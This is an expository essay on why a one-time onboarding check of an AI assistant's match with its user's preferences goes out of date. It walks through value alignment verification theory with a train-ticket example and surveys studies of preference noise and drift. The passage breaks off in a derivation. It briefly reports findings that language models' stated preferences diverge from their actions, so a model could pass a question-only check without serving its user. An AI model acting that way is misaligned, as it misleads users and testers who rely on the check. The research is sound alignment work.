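# Why a One-Time Check of a User's Preferences Can Fail: Changing and Influenceable Preferences

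## What a one-time preference check tests and what it takes for granted

A preference check tests whether an AI system's choices match what its user wants before the system gets permission to act for her. The natural time for it is onboarding, the first period of use, when the system learns about the user and she sets it up. A one-time check happens then and is never repeated, so it compares the system only with what the user wants on that day. Her preferences may change in the months that follow, and the system may be part of the reason. A result that was correct in spring can therefore be wrong by autumn, even if the test had no mistakes.

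The problem is now a practical one because assistants of this kind are consumer products. OpenAI launched "dots" on September 29, 2026, and its *Introducing dots* describes them as always-on agents that can work on their own. On December 2 the company opened them to subscribers of its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot learns what matters to its user and finds ways to help before the user asks. For example, it might notice that a television bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, and start a refund request once the user approves. Ortiz (2026) reported in *Dots opens up* that purchases inside ChatGPT also still need the user's approval. Each approval step that a user switches off makes it more important that the assistant has understood her.

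### Preferences, and why an answer can change

A user might let an assistant book her train journeys. Her preferences are what she would choose if shown the options, such as a cheap slow train or a fast expensive one. A reward function represents these preferences by giving each outcome a number for how much she wants it, so that of two trips she prefers the one with the higher number. Researchers use reward functions to model what a person wants, though hardly anyone could write down their own.

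The assistant has a policy, which is its rule for choosing an action in each situation (book, wait, ask, do nothing). It also has a user profile, which is whatever it has stored or learned about her preferences, such as a note that she dislikes early starts, a log of old bookings, or numbers in a neural network. A preference check is meant to show whether the profile is accurate, or at least whether the policy that results from it would satisfy her.

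Suppose the assistant asks her the same question at different times. On Monday she would take a train that costs £10 less and arrives an hour later. On Thursday, after a bad night, she would not, and a week later she gives her original answer again. This is response noise, which is variation in a person's answers to the same question that does not reflect a change in what they want.

Or suppose she starts a job with long hours, and an hour at home becomes worth more to her. Her preference has really changed, and the assistant had no part in it. This is called drift. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025), a review of 172 papers, gives the example of a social media user who at first wants entertainment but later wants to look after their mental health and click through less of it. A recommender that keeps serving entertainment no longer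 matches what the user wants.

An induced shift is a change in preferences that the system's own actions cause. If the assistant books the fast train by default for half a year, its user may come to find slow trains unbearable and be willing to pay for speed she once thought a waste of money. A single changed answer looks the same whether it comes from noise, drift or an induced shift, so a tester who sees only one answer from one day cannot tell them apart.

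### What checks look like in practice

Any check needs a record of what the user wants, and the most direct way to get one is to ask. Participants in the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) answered eight set-up questions about an imagined assistant, choosing each time between *Do it automatically*, *Ask me first* and *Never*. The questions included whether it should pay a necessary fee of under $40, buy an optional travel add-on the user never asked for, delete an obvious duplicate, or read private messages to fill in details. Someone can then compare the assistant's conduct with answers like these.

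A rehearsal comes closer to real use. Long, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *DoubleAgents*, built an assistant that organises a university seminar series, where a badly judged email to a famous professor is hard to take back. Before the assistant writes to anyone real, the user can watch it deal with simulated speakers, one of whom is busy and often ignores emails. A simulated day takes a minute or two. The user approves plans, corrects drafts and rewrites the assistant's rules as problems come up, and the corrected rules carry over to the live version. Long and colleagues chose this repeated, hands-on design because they think users cannot fully state their preferences in advance and often find out what they want by seeing the system act.

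Benchmarks do something similar without a live user. In *AdaptArena* (2026), a test for agents that operate websites, the agent receives the past behaviour of one of ten invented people and then a task whose instructions leave out the relevant preference. Reviewers checked all 480 tasks by hand to make sure each was ambiguous without the history and had a clear solution once the agent had inferred the right preference. This design makes scoring possible, but it also means the invented person already has a definite preference for the agent to find.

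Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, ran something close to a full onboarding check with twelve people in the UK. Each person filled in a survey, and a language model used the answers to write a description of them. The description guided an agent meant to answer questions about household energy as that person would. In an interview, participants corrected the description, responded to three hypothetical scenarios, and compared their responses with the agent's. When the responses differed widely, the participant's comments were added to the description and the agent tried again. Ten of the twelve later strongly agreed that their agent represented their preferences well.

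Fell then put new scenarios to the people and the agents separately. Agreement ranged from complete, at least in direction, for some participants to almost none for others. Some of the worst results concerned slower charging of electric cars when renewable power is scarce, which the interviews had not covered. People sometimes chose neither side of a question, which the agents never did. Twelve participants are too few to estimate how often such disagreement occurs, and Fell thinks some of it is ordinary response noise, since people are known to answer the same question differently even over short periods. Still, the participants had seen their agents do well on a few cases and inferred that they would do well on others. Whether that inference was justified depends on which cases they saw and what they could assume about the agent between those cases.

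### The driver's test

In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) gave that problem a mathematical form. They wanted a short list of questions that a person could put to any system, with the right answers certifying that the system was aligned with that person's reward function. They compare this to a driver's test, in which an examiner who cannot ride along for years picks a small number of situations and trusts that a driver who handles those will handle the rest.

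The setting is a Markov decision process, or MDP, the standard model of decisions over time. It consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability with which each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. A discount factor, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Pick a policy π and a starting state *s*, and the expected sum of discounted rewards is the value of that policy from that state, V^π(*s*). Write V*(*s*) for the best value that any policy could reach. Measuring all of this with the user's own reward function, Brown and colleagues define a policy as ε-aligned if

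V*(*s*) − V^π(*s*) ≤ ε for every state *s*.

This means that whatever state the system starts in, the user loses at most ε, on her own scale, compared with the best that anyone could have done for her. Exact alignment is the case ε = 0. The definition covers only the system's results, not its inner workings. Infinitely many reward functions lead to the same behaviour, so a system may use one quite unlike the user's and still be exactly aligned. Requiring this in every state is demanding, though, because a situation that comes up once in ten years counts as much as the daily commute.

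The test is the smallest set of available questions that keeps two error rates within limits chosen in advance. The false-pass rate is the probability that a system that is not ε-aligned passes, and the false-fail rate is the probability that an ε-aligned system fails. Both limits are necessary because a tester could meet either one alone without asking any questions, by passing every system or by failing every system.

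Brown and colleagues also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features known to both the user and the system. For train trips, the features could be money saved and time saved, each with its own weight. This assumption is less restrictive than it sounds, because the features can be arbitrarily complex and can include ones learned by a neural network.

Suppose a system compares courses of events by a weighted sum of their features. The tester describes two courses of events and asks which is better. Let *d* be the features of the one the user prefers minus the features of the other. A system with weights *w* gives the user's answer exactly when *w*·*d* is greater than zero. If each possible set of weights is a point in space (a flat plane if there are two features), the points where *w*·*d* equals zero form a straight boundary through the origin, and only the weights on one side of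 it give the user's answer. Reversing the sign of every weight reverses the answer, so the two sides are equal halves and one question removes half of all possible weightings. Another question, with a boundary at a different angle, removes part of what remains, and after several questions only a narrow wedge is left, with the user's own weights inside it.

### Two questions about money and time

Suppose the train traveller weighs money saved at 0.6 and time saved at 0.4, counting money in units of £10 and time in hours. Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes none of her choices, so we can scale them to add up to 1. A system under test then puts some weight *t* on time and 1 − *t* on money, and the only unknown is *t*.

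In the cheap-train question, the cheap train saves £10 compared with the alternative but takes an hour longer, so the feature difference is (1, −1). The user's sum is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. This is positive, so she takes the cheap train. A system gives the same answer if (1 − *t*) − *t* is positive, that is, if *t* is below 1/2.

In the fast-train question, the fast train saves £10 less and two hours more, a difference of (−1, 2). Her sum is −0.6 + 0.8 = 0.2, again positive, so she takes the fast train. A system makes the same choice if −(1 − *t*) + 2*t* is positive, which means *t* is above 1/3.

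A system passes both questions only if its weight on time, *t*, is between 1/3 and 1/2, and every system in that range passes, including one with her own weight of 0.4. If *t* were spread evenly between 0 and 1 across systems, one in six would pass.

A system with *t* = 0.45 passes but can still make a mistake. Suppose a third kind of offer lets the user pay £30 more to save four hours, a difference of (−3, 4). The user's sum is −1.8 + 1.6 = −0.2, so she would decline. The system's sum is −1.65 + 1.8 = 0.15, so it buys the ticket. The mistake leaves her 0.2 worse off on her own scale. If this were the only decision the assistant ever made, a tester with ε set at 0.2 or higher would accept the system, and one who wanted exact alignment would have to add a question about the £30 ticket. Only systems with *t* below 3/7, or about 0.43, would pass that question. The cheap-train question would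 then be redundant, because any *t* below 3/7 is also below 1/2.

So how good a test is depends on how well its questions match the decisions the system will face. Fell's participants were not asked about car charging, one of the areas where their agents went wrong.

### Why the system has to be rational

The check assumes that a system acts on the same weights it uses to answer questions. Brown and colleagues ensure this by assuming that the system is rational, meaning that in every state it takes only actions that maximise its expected discounted reward under some reward function of its own. A tester can then infer the reward function from the system's answers and use it to predict behaviour, including in situations that no question covered. Without that assumption, the tester can't infer anything further from two correct answers about trains.

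Assuming only that a system is rational does not rule out any policy, because every policy maximises a reward that is zero everywhere. A system with that reward might choose the right train by luck. The test excludes it by requiring sums strictly greater than zero, which weights of zero cannot produce.

The assumption fits the language models behind current assistants fairly well in one respect. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted a single ranking of outcomes to the pairwise choices of each of seven language models, and the rankings predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. But the paper's main finding is a gap between those rankings and what the models do. *Mind the Gap* (2026) also describes a difference between the preferences language models state and how they behave, which psychologists have long observed in people. Most earlier studies had only asked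 models what they preferred, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) tried to get around this problem by making twenty models carry out the tasks they chose. A check made up only of questions is reliable only if a system's answers match its actions, because a system whose answers and actions differ can pass without serving its user.

This assumption makes alignment much easier to check. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether a neural network of the simplest layered kind has a given alignment property on all its inputs is NP-hard, which in practice makes it infeasible for large networks. For systems that can run arbitrary programs, the question is undecidable, meaning no procedure can answer it in every case. These results apply to systems in general, but some special cases are easier, including a rational system with a weighted-sum reward.

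### What each kind of question can prove

To build an exact test, the tester works out her own best policy. In every state, she pairs each best action with each inferior one and computes the difference between the features that would follow. Each pair gives an inequality like the ones in the train example. Brown and colleagues call the set of weights that satisfy all of these inequalities the aligned reward polytope. They prove that any rational system with weights inside it is exactly aligned, which means that every policy that is best by the system's reward is also best by the user's. Linear programming, a standard optimisation method, then removes the redundant inequalities. The tester does this once and can reuse the result on any number of systems.

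What remains is to find out whether a particular system's weights are inside. The cost depends on what the tester may ask.

If the system can report its weights, one query is enough. If it reports the reward of individual states, the tester can solve for the weights with at most one query per feature, or two in the train example. If it reports only long-run values (how good it is to be in a state, or to take a certain action there), she can work backwards to the rewards with at most *k*(*m* + 1) queries, where *k* is the number of features and *m* is the largest number of states that any single action can lead to. With two features and three possible next states per action, the maximum is eight queries.

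Comparison questions also suffice. Brown and colleagues rely on an earlier result about random cuts, which shows that the region of surviving weights shrinks exponentially as comparisons accumulate, so the number needed for an accurate test grows only logarithmically. Comparisons are especially relevant to an ordinary user, because she cannot read a commercial assistant's weights, if it even has weights of this kind, but she can ask it which of two plans it would pick.

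Brown and colleagues prove that, without assuming the system is rational, a tester cannot exactly verify its alignment from any finite number of observed actions. Their proof uses a system that acts at random. If a state has four possible moves and only one is right, the random system makes the right move five times in a row with probability 1/1024. A longer run of good behaviour is better evidence of alignment, but the probability of a false pass stays above zero however long the tester watches.

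### Gridworlds and simulated driving

Brown and colleagues first tried their tests in gridworlds, small boards on which a simulated robot moves from square to square. On one board, an island, the goal square is worth 50 points, each ordinary square is worth -1, and each water square is worth -50. Two comparison questions are enough to verify any rational robot on this board. One checks that the robot prefers reaching the goal to wandering over more ordinary squares, and the other checks that it prefers crossing ordinary squares to crossing water.

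They also devised three shortcut tests for systems that reveal only their actions. Each test picks certain squares and checks whether the robot's move there is one the user would call best. On a range of random boards, with misaligned robots given randomly drawn rewards, asking for weights or for comparisons caught every bad robot, as it must in theory. The most accurate action-based test chose its squares using a method for teaching robots by example. It was nearly perfect but occasionally passed a bad robot. Another needed fewer questions but passed more bad robots. The crudest covered every square where the choice of move matters a lot, and it got longer on larger boards even when the user's reward was no more complicated. All the robots were built to be rational, so the experiment doesn't show how well the tests would work on a system that isn't.

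The driving experiments come closer to a real onboarding because the tester cannot write down her reward function and can only say which of two manoeuvres she prefers. A program asks her for a series of these preferences and uses them to estimate the weights in her reward function. It then turns her answers into a test by removing repeated questions, questions where the two manoeuvres are nearly equally good (closer than ε), and any other redundant questions. A robot passes if it agrees with her on all the remaining questions.

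In trials with a simulated person, whose answers all came from a hidden reward function, the best tests correctly classified every robot as aligned or misaligned. A robot counted as aligned if it agreed with the hidden reward on all the sufficiently clear-cut questions from a pool of over a thousand. One perfect test kept only six of the hundred questions that the simulated person had answered, so those six in effect predicted the answers to many more. Collecting more than about fifty answers brought little further improvement.

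With real people the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of robots that the researchers had tried to balance between aligned and misaligned, so guessing would score about half. The figure is rough, partly because this was a pilot study with the researchers themselves as participants. They also decided which robots were truly aligned by looking at a drive that each robot's reward would produce and judging whether it seemed reasonable, a procedure they describe as unjustified because it ignores situations that a sensible drive rarely reaches. The errors show that noisy answers reduce accuracy even before preferences have had time to change. When the researchers raised ε and threw out more of the close calls, accuracy at first improved, because those were the questions on which human answers were noisy and good robots failed for no good reason. Past a certain point the test became too lax, and false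 passes became the main source of error.

No full user study accompanied the pilot, which is typical of the field. McKinlay and colleagues found that most evaluations of value alignment rely on simulations or theoretical proofs.

### Two specially built environments

The tests described so far each certify a system for one environment, such as a single board. Brown and colleagues also prove a stronger result for a tester who can build any environment and see everything the system would do in it. This tester needs only two environments to verify ε-alignment across an infinite family of others.

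The tester rescales the user's reward so that her worst state is worth 0 and her best state 1. In every other state of both constructed environments, the system can either stay permanently or take a gamble that leads to the best state with some probability and to the worst state otherwise. A rational system stays if it rates its present state above the gamble. For each state, the tester sets the probability of reaching the best state slightly below the user's own rating of that state in the first environment and slightly above it in the second. To pass, the system must stay in all these states in the first environment and gamble in all of them in the second.

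The margin on either side is ε(1 − γ)/2, which is 0.05 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 1 (the highest possible total is 10). If the user rates a state at 0.7, one environment therefore offers a gamble at 65% and the other offers one at 75%. A system that refuses the first and takes the second must rate the state between 0.65 and 0.75. Brown and colleagues show that if the system's ratings are this close to the user's in every state, the user loses at most ε in any environment with the same states and the same reward, even if the available actions and their consequences are different.

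"Two queries" understates the work, because each query returns a complete policy. With a thousand states, the tester inspects nearly two thousand choices, which nobody could do with a deployed assistant in the actual world. The theorem's coverage is still remarkable. It allows the actions, the probabilities of their outcomes and the starting state to change, but it explicitly requires the user's reward function to stay the same.

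### One user on one day

All of the results above depend on that condition. The definition of ε-alignment uses a reward function that assigns a number to each state, regardless of time. A false-pass rate of zero means that no system passes if it is misaligned with the one reward function the tester used to write the questions. Brown and colleagues' assumption is common. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing alignment methods generally model a person's preferences with a single, unchanging reward function. In their broader model, the reward function can change, and an ordinary MDP is the special case with only one possible reward function.

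Newer frameworks loosen the assumption but still rely on it. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) drops the idea of a single true reward and considers whether a system meets requirements drawn at random from a population of them. The guarantee applies to that population, so it no longer covers a user whose requirements move outside it.

A fixed reward function can represent changing preferences if the description of each state includes the date and the user's mood and circumstances. It can then rate a slow train well this year and badly next year. But the user would have to state at onboarding what she will prefer in future circumstances, such as a job she does not yet have. Carroll and colleagues add that enlarging the state doesn't settle which version of her should do the rating.

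McKinlay and colleagues conclude that assessing alignment is "not a one-off exercise". To see why, suppose the train traveller's new job raises her weight on time from 0.4 to 0.6. If she were asked the cheap-train question today, she would turn the train down. The assistant still uses a weight of 0.4, but it would pass the old test again because the test contains her old answers.

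## How much people's preferences change on their own

The traveller whose new job made her time more valuable is an invented case. The studies of how often real people's preferences change in this way cover periods of roughly a week, three months and nearly two years. They measured different things, from judgements about kidney patients to general wishes for how an AI should behave, so their results can't be combined into a single curve of change over time. In all of them, it is hard to tell drift from response noise.

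### Choosing between kidney patients, over about a week

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney. Eight facts described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children, years of life the transplant would add, and past violent crimes. Each session had 60 pairs of patients and took about 22 minutes. The researchers invited people to five sessions about two days apart, and completing all five took a little over eight days. The results cover only the 404 people, out of 1,410 who started, who gave valid answers in at least three sessions.

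Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The order of the facts and each patient's side of the screen changed at random so that people would not recognise the repeated pairs. On average, people departed from their most frequent choice for a pair about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Choices were steadiest when seven of the eight facts favoured the same patient, and much less steady when the facts were evenly split.

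These percentages don't measure how fast preferences drift, because they combine questions repeated within a session with questions repeated on different days. They are also lower than the chance that two answers to the same question differ. If a person gives her usual answer 90% of the time, her two answers will differ on 18% of repeated questions (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), since either answer may be the unusual one.

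Keswani and colleagues argue that the instability is more than random noise. It was greater on pairs that a participant found difficult and among people who weighed many facts, and slightly greater among those who took longer to answer. But a person with fixed preferences would also be less consistent on difficult pairs, because a small lapse of attention can change her choice when two patients are almost equal by her own standards, but not when they are far apart. The same thing happened in Brown and colleagues' driving pilot.

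Their second measure is better evidence of drift. They fitted a separate statistical model to each person's 60 answers from each session, then checked how often the models from two sessions agreed on 10,000 new random pairs, after correcting for chance agreement. Agreement was lower when the sessions were further apart, but the correlation was only −0.12, so the time between sessions explains very little of the variation. Still, noise alone should not make agreement fall as the gap grows, so this looks like a small real change in preferences, or fatigue that builds up over sessions.

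### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues then split participants at the median on both measures, the steadiness of their answers and the steadiness of their fitted models. Both were steady in 147 people and neither was in 153. Another 49 people had steady answers but unsteady models, and 55 had the reverse. A median split puts about half the people on the unsteady side of each measure no matter how steady everyone is, so we can't use these counts to estimate what share of people are unstable.

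People with steady answers tended to use fewer facts, and as the sessions went on they relied more and more on the one that mattered most to them. They may have been tired and fallen back on a shortcut, or repeated practice may have helped them work out what they thought. People with unsteady answers but steady models weighed many facts in roughly the same way throughout. Among people who were unsteady on both measures, the weights changed a good deal between sessions. They also answered faster than the other people with unsteady answers, which may mean they gave each pair less thought.

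The difference between these explanations matters because an assistant should follow a user who has worked out what she thinks but ignore her lapses when she is tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that a record of choices is not enough to tell which explanation fits a particular person, because it doesn't include her reasons.

Keswani and colleagues trained a small neural network on each person's answers and tested it on answers left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least steady group than for the steadiest. They also trained networks on one session and tested them on all the later ones. For the least steady group, errors increased with the number of questions since training in three of four cases, and the fourth narrowly missed statistical significance. The increase was smaller for the other groups.

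Most of the difference between the groups was there from the start, though. For networks trained on the first session, the fitted error rate began at about 14% for the steadiest group and 24% for the least steady, and the later growth was smaller than this ten-point gap. Over a single week, a profile of someone in the least steady group is wrong mainly because her answers are hard to predict even at the start, and less because the profile is out of date.

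Most of the participants presumably had little practice allocating kidneys, and their choices had no real consequences. Someone who takes the same train every Friday probably has steadier views about it. But a week is a short time, and Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods.

### The score a perfect profile can expect

Noise limits how well any system can do on a preference check that uses fresh answers from the user. Take a profile that contains the user's usual answer to every question, so that nobody could improve it. The check has 20 questions with two options each, and the pass mark is 18. Suppose that she gives her usual answer to each question with probability *q*, independently of the others. The profile passes if she departs from her usual answers at most twice:

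P(pass) = *q*²⁰ + 20*q*¹⁹(1 − *q*) + 190*q*¹⁸(1 − *q*)²

The terms are the probabilities of 20, 19 and 18 matches. With *q* = 0.9 they are 0.122, 0.270 and 0.285, which add up to 0.68. With *q* = 0.8 the total is 0.21. So the perfect profile fails about one check in three if the user is 90% consistent, and about four in five if she is 80% consistent, as Keswani's participants were on the least steady pairs. Even at 94%, their consistency on the steadiest pair, it fails about one check in nine.

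Real profiles are less accurate than this, because a system has to learn the user's usual answers from noisy ones. The simplest method is to store her answers at onboarding. A stored answer matches a new one if both are her usual answer or both are the unusual one. If she gives her usual answer 90% of the time, the probability of a match is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. Such a profile matches at least 18 of 20 new answers only 27% of the time, even though nothing about the user has changed.

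The same method gives the chance of passing when the user really has changed her mind about one or two of the questions and the profile does not yet reflect the change.

| Situation | User 90% consistent | User 80% consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Profile holds her usual answer to every question | 68% | 21% |
| Same profile, but she has since changed her mind on one question | 45% | 11% |
| Same profile, but she has since changed her mind on two questions | 21% | 5% |
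| Profile copies her answers from onboarding | 27% | 2% |
| Perfect profile; tester asks each question three times and counts the majority answer | 98% | 65% |

A single check still gives weak evidence of whether a profile is out of date. With a user who is 90% consistent, a profile that is out of date on two questions fails 79% of the time and a perfect one 32%, so failure is about two and a half times as likely when the profile is stale. A tester could lower the pass mark so that fewer perfect profiles fail, but more stale ones would then pass. Asking every question three times, for a total of 60, works much better, but only if the user answers afresh each time instead of repeating what she remembers saying.

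Fell's study of energy agents used only a few scenarios per person and repeated no questions, so it could not measure how much of the disagreement was noise.

### New experiences, over two weeks

The best data on everyday preferences come from *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether language models notice that a user's preferences have changed. The researchers wanted their simulated users to change about as often as real people do, so they surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks, about every two weeks. Each time, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 everyday preferences, such as those about spicy food, crowded places, competition and planning ahead. The full dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

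Participants also described something new they planned to do in the next two weeks. They picked six preferences that the plan could change and gave each one a rating. In the following survey, they said whether the plan had gone ahead and rated the same six again. Li and colleagues counted an event as changing preferences if between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points, which is half the length of the scale. Of the 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings, 17.5% met this criterion (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%). In these cases, the ratings that moved changed by an average of 3.64 points.

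The result depends heavily on the threshold. If a one-point move is enough, 70% of events count as changing preferences, compared with 46% at two points and 7% at four. A one-point move on a seven-point scale could easily be noise, so the three-point threshold is sensible, but even a three-point move does not show that the event caused the change.

Events that fell through would be a natural comparison. If someone plans a first climbing trip and then cancels it, any change in her ratings two weeks later happened without the trip. Li and colleagues recorded which events were delayed or cancelled, but they left them out of the estimate and give no rate for them. Without that rate, it is impossible to know how much of the 17.5% is due to the events.

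Noise alone could produce the whole effect if each rating had a fixed chance of roughly 13% of moving three points or more for reasons unrelated to the event, independently of the other five. About 17.5% of events would then meet the criterion. A 13% chance seems high for so large a move, but not impossible when people fill in long surveys every two weeks. Independent noise may not be the full explanation, though, because an average of 2.6 ratings moved in the events that counted, and such noise would give about 2.2. Real events may well shift several related preferences together, but a participant who clicks through a page without reading it could also change several ratings at once.

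The 17.5% also comes from an unusual two weeks. The participants had picked something new to do, and they chose the six preferences they thought it might affect. Most preferences probably change less in an ordinary two weeks.

The sample was unusual too. All but one of the 160 participants were between 18 and 39, 80% were single, and 87% worked in data annotation or AI training. People who label data might rate events more carefully than others, or more mechanically. Young single people may also have more new experiences ahead of them than retired couples do. Li and colleagues have released the ratings and the status of each event, so other researchers can make the missing comparison.

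They also asked participants to predict their own later ratings. The new data allow a direct test of what economists call projection bias, people's tendency to expect their future tastes to be more like their present ones than they turn out to be. If this bias holds for everyday preferences, a user asked at onboarding how she expects to change would tend to predict too little change.

### Temporary interests, over a month

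Records of behaviour avoid some of the problems of surveys, since nobody has to describe their own tastes. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) bases a benchmark for personal assistants on more than a million social media actions by 200 users over 30 days, an average of over 4,000 per user. However, it can't show how any one person changed over the month. To protect privacy, the underlying dataset pools the histories of about ten real people with similar interests and draws each "user" from the pool. What people click on also depends on what the platform shows them, so even intact histories would not show preferences changing entirely on their own.

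The benchmark still offers a useful distinction between lasting preferences and short-term intents, such as an interest in a city before a trip or in a product before buying it, which end when the occasion passes. Telling the two apart takes a lot of evidence. Nearly 64% of the actions were skips, and a person may skip a post because she dislikes it, is in a hurry or isn't paying attention. A lasting preference is added to a user's profile only if at least 20 explicit actions, such as likes or saves, or a larger number of implicit ones support it. The threshold for a short-term intent is much lower because there is less time for evidence to build up.

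The train traveller might insist on refundable tickets during the month her father is in hospital. If she sets up her assistant that month, she will answer sincerely, and a check the same day will confirm her answers. By the next month the profile will be wrong, although in a sense she has only gone back to her usual preferences. A short-term intent can therefore look like a change of preference both when it starts and when it ends.

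### General wishes, over 22 months

Over the longest period, about 22 months, preferences seem very stable. In 2023, participants in the PRISM study described in their own words how an AI model should behave. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) later showed 530 of them what they had written and asked if it still represented their preferences. Of these, 488 (92%) agreed or strongly agreed that it did.

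Participants gained a lot of experience with AI between 2023 and 2025. The share who used language models every day rose from 5% to 32%, and the share who had never used one fell from 19% to 2%. If people's wishes depended much on familiarity with the technology, they should have changed over this period. Kirk and colleagues also sorted the topics people mentioned into 20 themes and compared the two years. The only theme that clearly became more common was a desire for guidance tailored to the user, which rose from 42% of participants to 50%.

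The 92% is probably too high, because participants saw their old answer before they judged it. Agreeing is easy, and few people like to reject what they wrote. When Kirk and colleagues invited them to edit the text to reflect their current preferences, 248 people, or 47%, changed something. Since 488 agreed and 248 edited, at least 206 of the 530 did both. Most edits seem to have been modest (121 characters on average, counting each one added, removed or replaced). Some only corrected the wording, while others added exceptions or dropped a rule. A stricter test would have had people write a new description before they saw the old one.

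In their descriptions, many participants asked for an AI that is honest, unbiased, polite or accurate, and few of them seem likely to stop wanting honesty within two years. General wishes like these can stay the same while the choices that follow from them change. Someone can want "useful, personalised help" throughout and still switch from cheap trains to fast ones.

In the same study, people who said their general wishes had lasted nearly two years were less consistent about particular choices. In each trial, participants talked with four AI models at once, then rated the four conversations from 0 to 100 and also ranked them. The highest-rated conversation was also ranked first in only 69% of trials, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Participants made both judgements about the same conversations within minutes of each other, so drift cannot explain the difference. Some of the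 difference comes from the two ways of asking, and participants may sometimes have found the models hard to tell apart.

### Preferences that do not exist yet

At onboarding, a user may not yet have a preference on many questions. Psychologists have argued since at least the 1990s that people construct many of their preferences when they have to make a choice, using whatever they have just seen and learned, rather than simply recalling an answer they already hold.

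Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, apply this idea to shopping assistants, using a classification of product features from economics. A person can state a preference about a search feature as soon as someone asks. She can judge an experience feature only after seeing or trying examples, and a credence feature only after getting an explanation. For a rail journey, the departure time would usually be a search feature. Sleeping on a night train is an experience feature for someone who has never been on one, and a semi-flexible fare that costs £12 more is a credence feature for someone who doesn't know what it allows.

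In a test of the classification, 25 people imagined buying a sweater. For each of ten features, such as the neckline or the material, they could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. All of them asked for help at least once, and 44% asked for both examples and explanations. People went on to state a preference in 85% of cases after seeing examples and in 75% of cases after an explanation.

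This shows that people can often answer with some help, but not that their answers would last. Any written answer counted as a preference, and nobody asked the participants again a week later. The study also shows that a fixed questionnaire suits some users better than others. Apart from the gender the sweater was made for, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so the designer of an onboarding check can't know in advance which questions a particular user is ready to answer.

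A preference that forms after onboarding is not strictly drift, because there was no earlier preference to change. But it can look like drift if the set-up questions forced the user to choose. She might pick the night train more or less at random, have that choice stored in her profile as a preference, and give the opposite answer after one sleepless trip. A profile that could record "no preference yet" would at least mark where later changes are likely. The HorizonBench ratings may include similar cases. A move from the neutral midpoint of 4 to a 7 is exactly three points, and the planned events were new experiences, so some of the large changes may have been preferences forming for the first time.

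Saracay and colleagues also tested how well assistants help users form their preferences. In their simulated shop, users began with opinions on only a few of the features that would matter to them, an average of about 4 out of 37 in the fashion section. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the right item 94% of the time when it received the full set of preferences in advance. When it instead had to talk to the user for up to five turns and she then chose from its recommendations, the user chose the right item only 28% of the time. One reason was that the assistants explained too little and showed too few useful examples, so users couldn't recognise the right item even when it was on the list. The simulated users never changed or forgot a preference once they had formed it, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge makes them easier to work with than real people.

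### How long each part of a profile is likely to last

The evidence suggests that different parts of the train traveller's profile will go out of date at very different rates. Her broad wishes, such as that the assistant should be honest and explain itself, will probably need only small changes over a year or two. Her answers on close calls between money and time may vary from day to day, but over a week most of that variation is probably noise. An assistant that rewrites its profile of her after every surprising answer would therefore mostly be reacting to her lapses of attention.

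The preferences most likely to change substantially within weeks are those tied to something new in the user's life, those tied to a passing situation, and those she had barely formed when she set up the assistant. A reasonable guess is that after one new experience in six, several of the preferences it touches change substantially within two weeks, though this estimate is more likely too high than too low. Until someone analyses the cancelled events, we won't know whether noise accounts for a small part of that figure or nearly all of it.

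Neither HorizonBench nor PRISM-X followed the same person's everyday choices, such as which train to take, for a year or more. The HorizonBench surveys covered three months, and PRISM-X covered 22 months but asked only about general wishes for AI. People may keep an assistant for years, but a designer deciding how long an onboarding check stays valid for everyday choices has no measured rate of drift to use.

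## How a passed check goes out of date

A passed check goes out of date in the same way whether the user's preferences drift quickly or slowly. Suppose the train traveller sets up her assistant in spring. Her weight on time is 0.4, the assistant's profile has the same number, and the assistant passes the two-question check, so she lets it buy tickets without asking her. In summer she starts the job with longer hours, and her weight on time rises to, say, 0.55. She doesn't tell the assistant about the job because it doesn't seem relevant to train tickets. The profile keeps the old weight and the permission has no end date, so in autumn the assistant is still buying tickets according to her spring preferences.

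One of her two answers has reversed. Saving £10 but losing an hour used to be worth 0.2 to her and is now worth 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so in the cheap-train question she would turn the cheap train down. In the fast-train question she still takes the fast train, by a wider margin than before.

The user's stored answers require a weight on time between 1/3 and 1/2, but her current answers require a weight above 1/2. Every system that passes a test based on the stored answers is therefore wrong about her now. If the tester reuses those answers, the assistant still passes, while a system that had learned her current preferences would fail.

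Each time the cheap-train offer comes up, the assistant's choice leaves her 0.10 worse off on her own scale. She loses more on other decisions. In spring, for example, she would have declined to pay £30 extra to save four hours. The assistant still declines that offer, although it is now worth −1.35 + 2.2 = 0.85 to her.

### How far the guarantee weakens

Brown and colleagues assume a fixed reward function. But their definition of ε-alignment, which limits the user's loss to ε, is enough to derive a bound for a reward function that changes.

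Suppose the user's reward for each step changes by at most *d*, up or down, and the discount factor is γ as before. The value of any policy then changes by at most *d* + γ*d* + γ²*d* + …, which adds up to *d*/(1 − γ). So the system's policy may be worth up to *d*/(1 − γ) less to her than it was. The best achievable value may also have risen by up to *d*/(1 − γ), because whichever policy is best now was worth no more than the old best by her old rewards. Adding the two changes to the original tolerance gives, for every state *s*,

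new V*(*s*) − new V^π(*s*) ≤ ε + 2*d*/(1 − γ).

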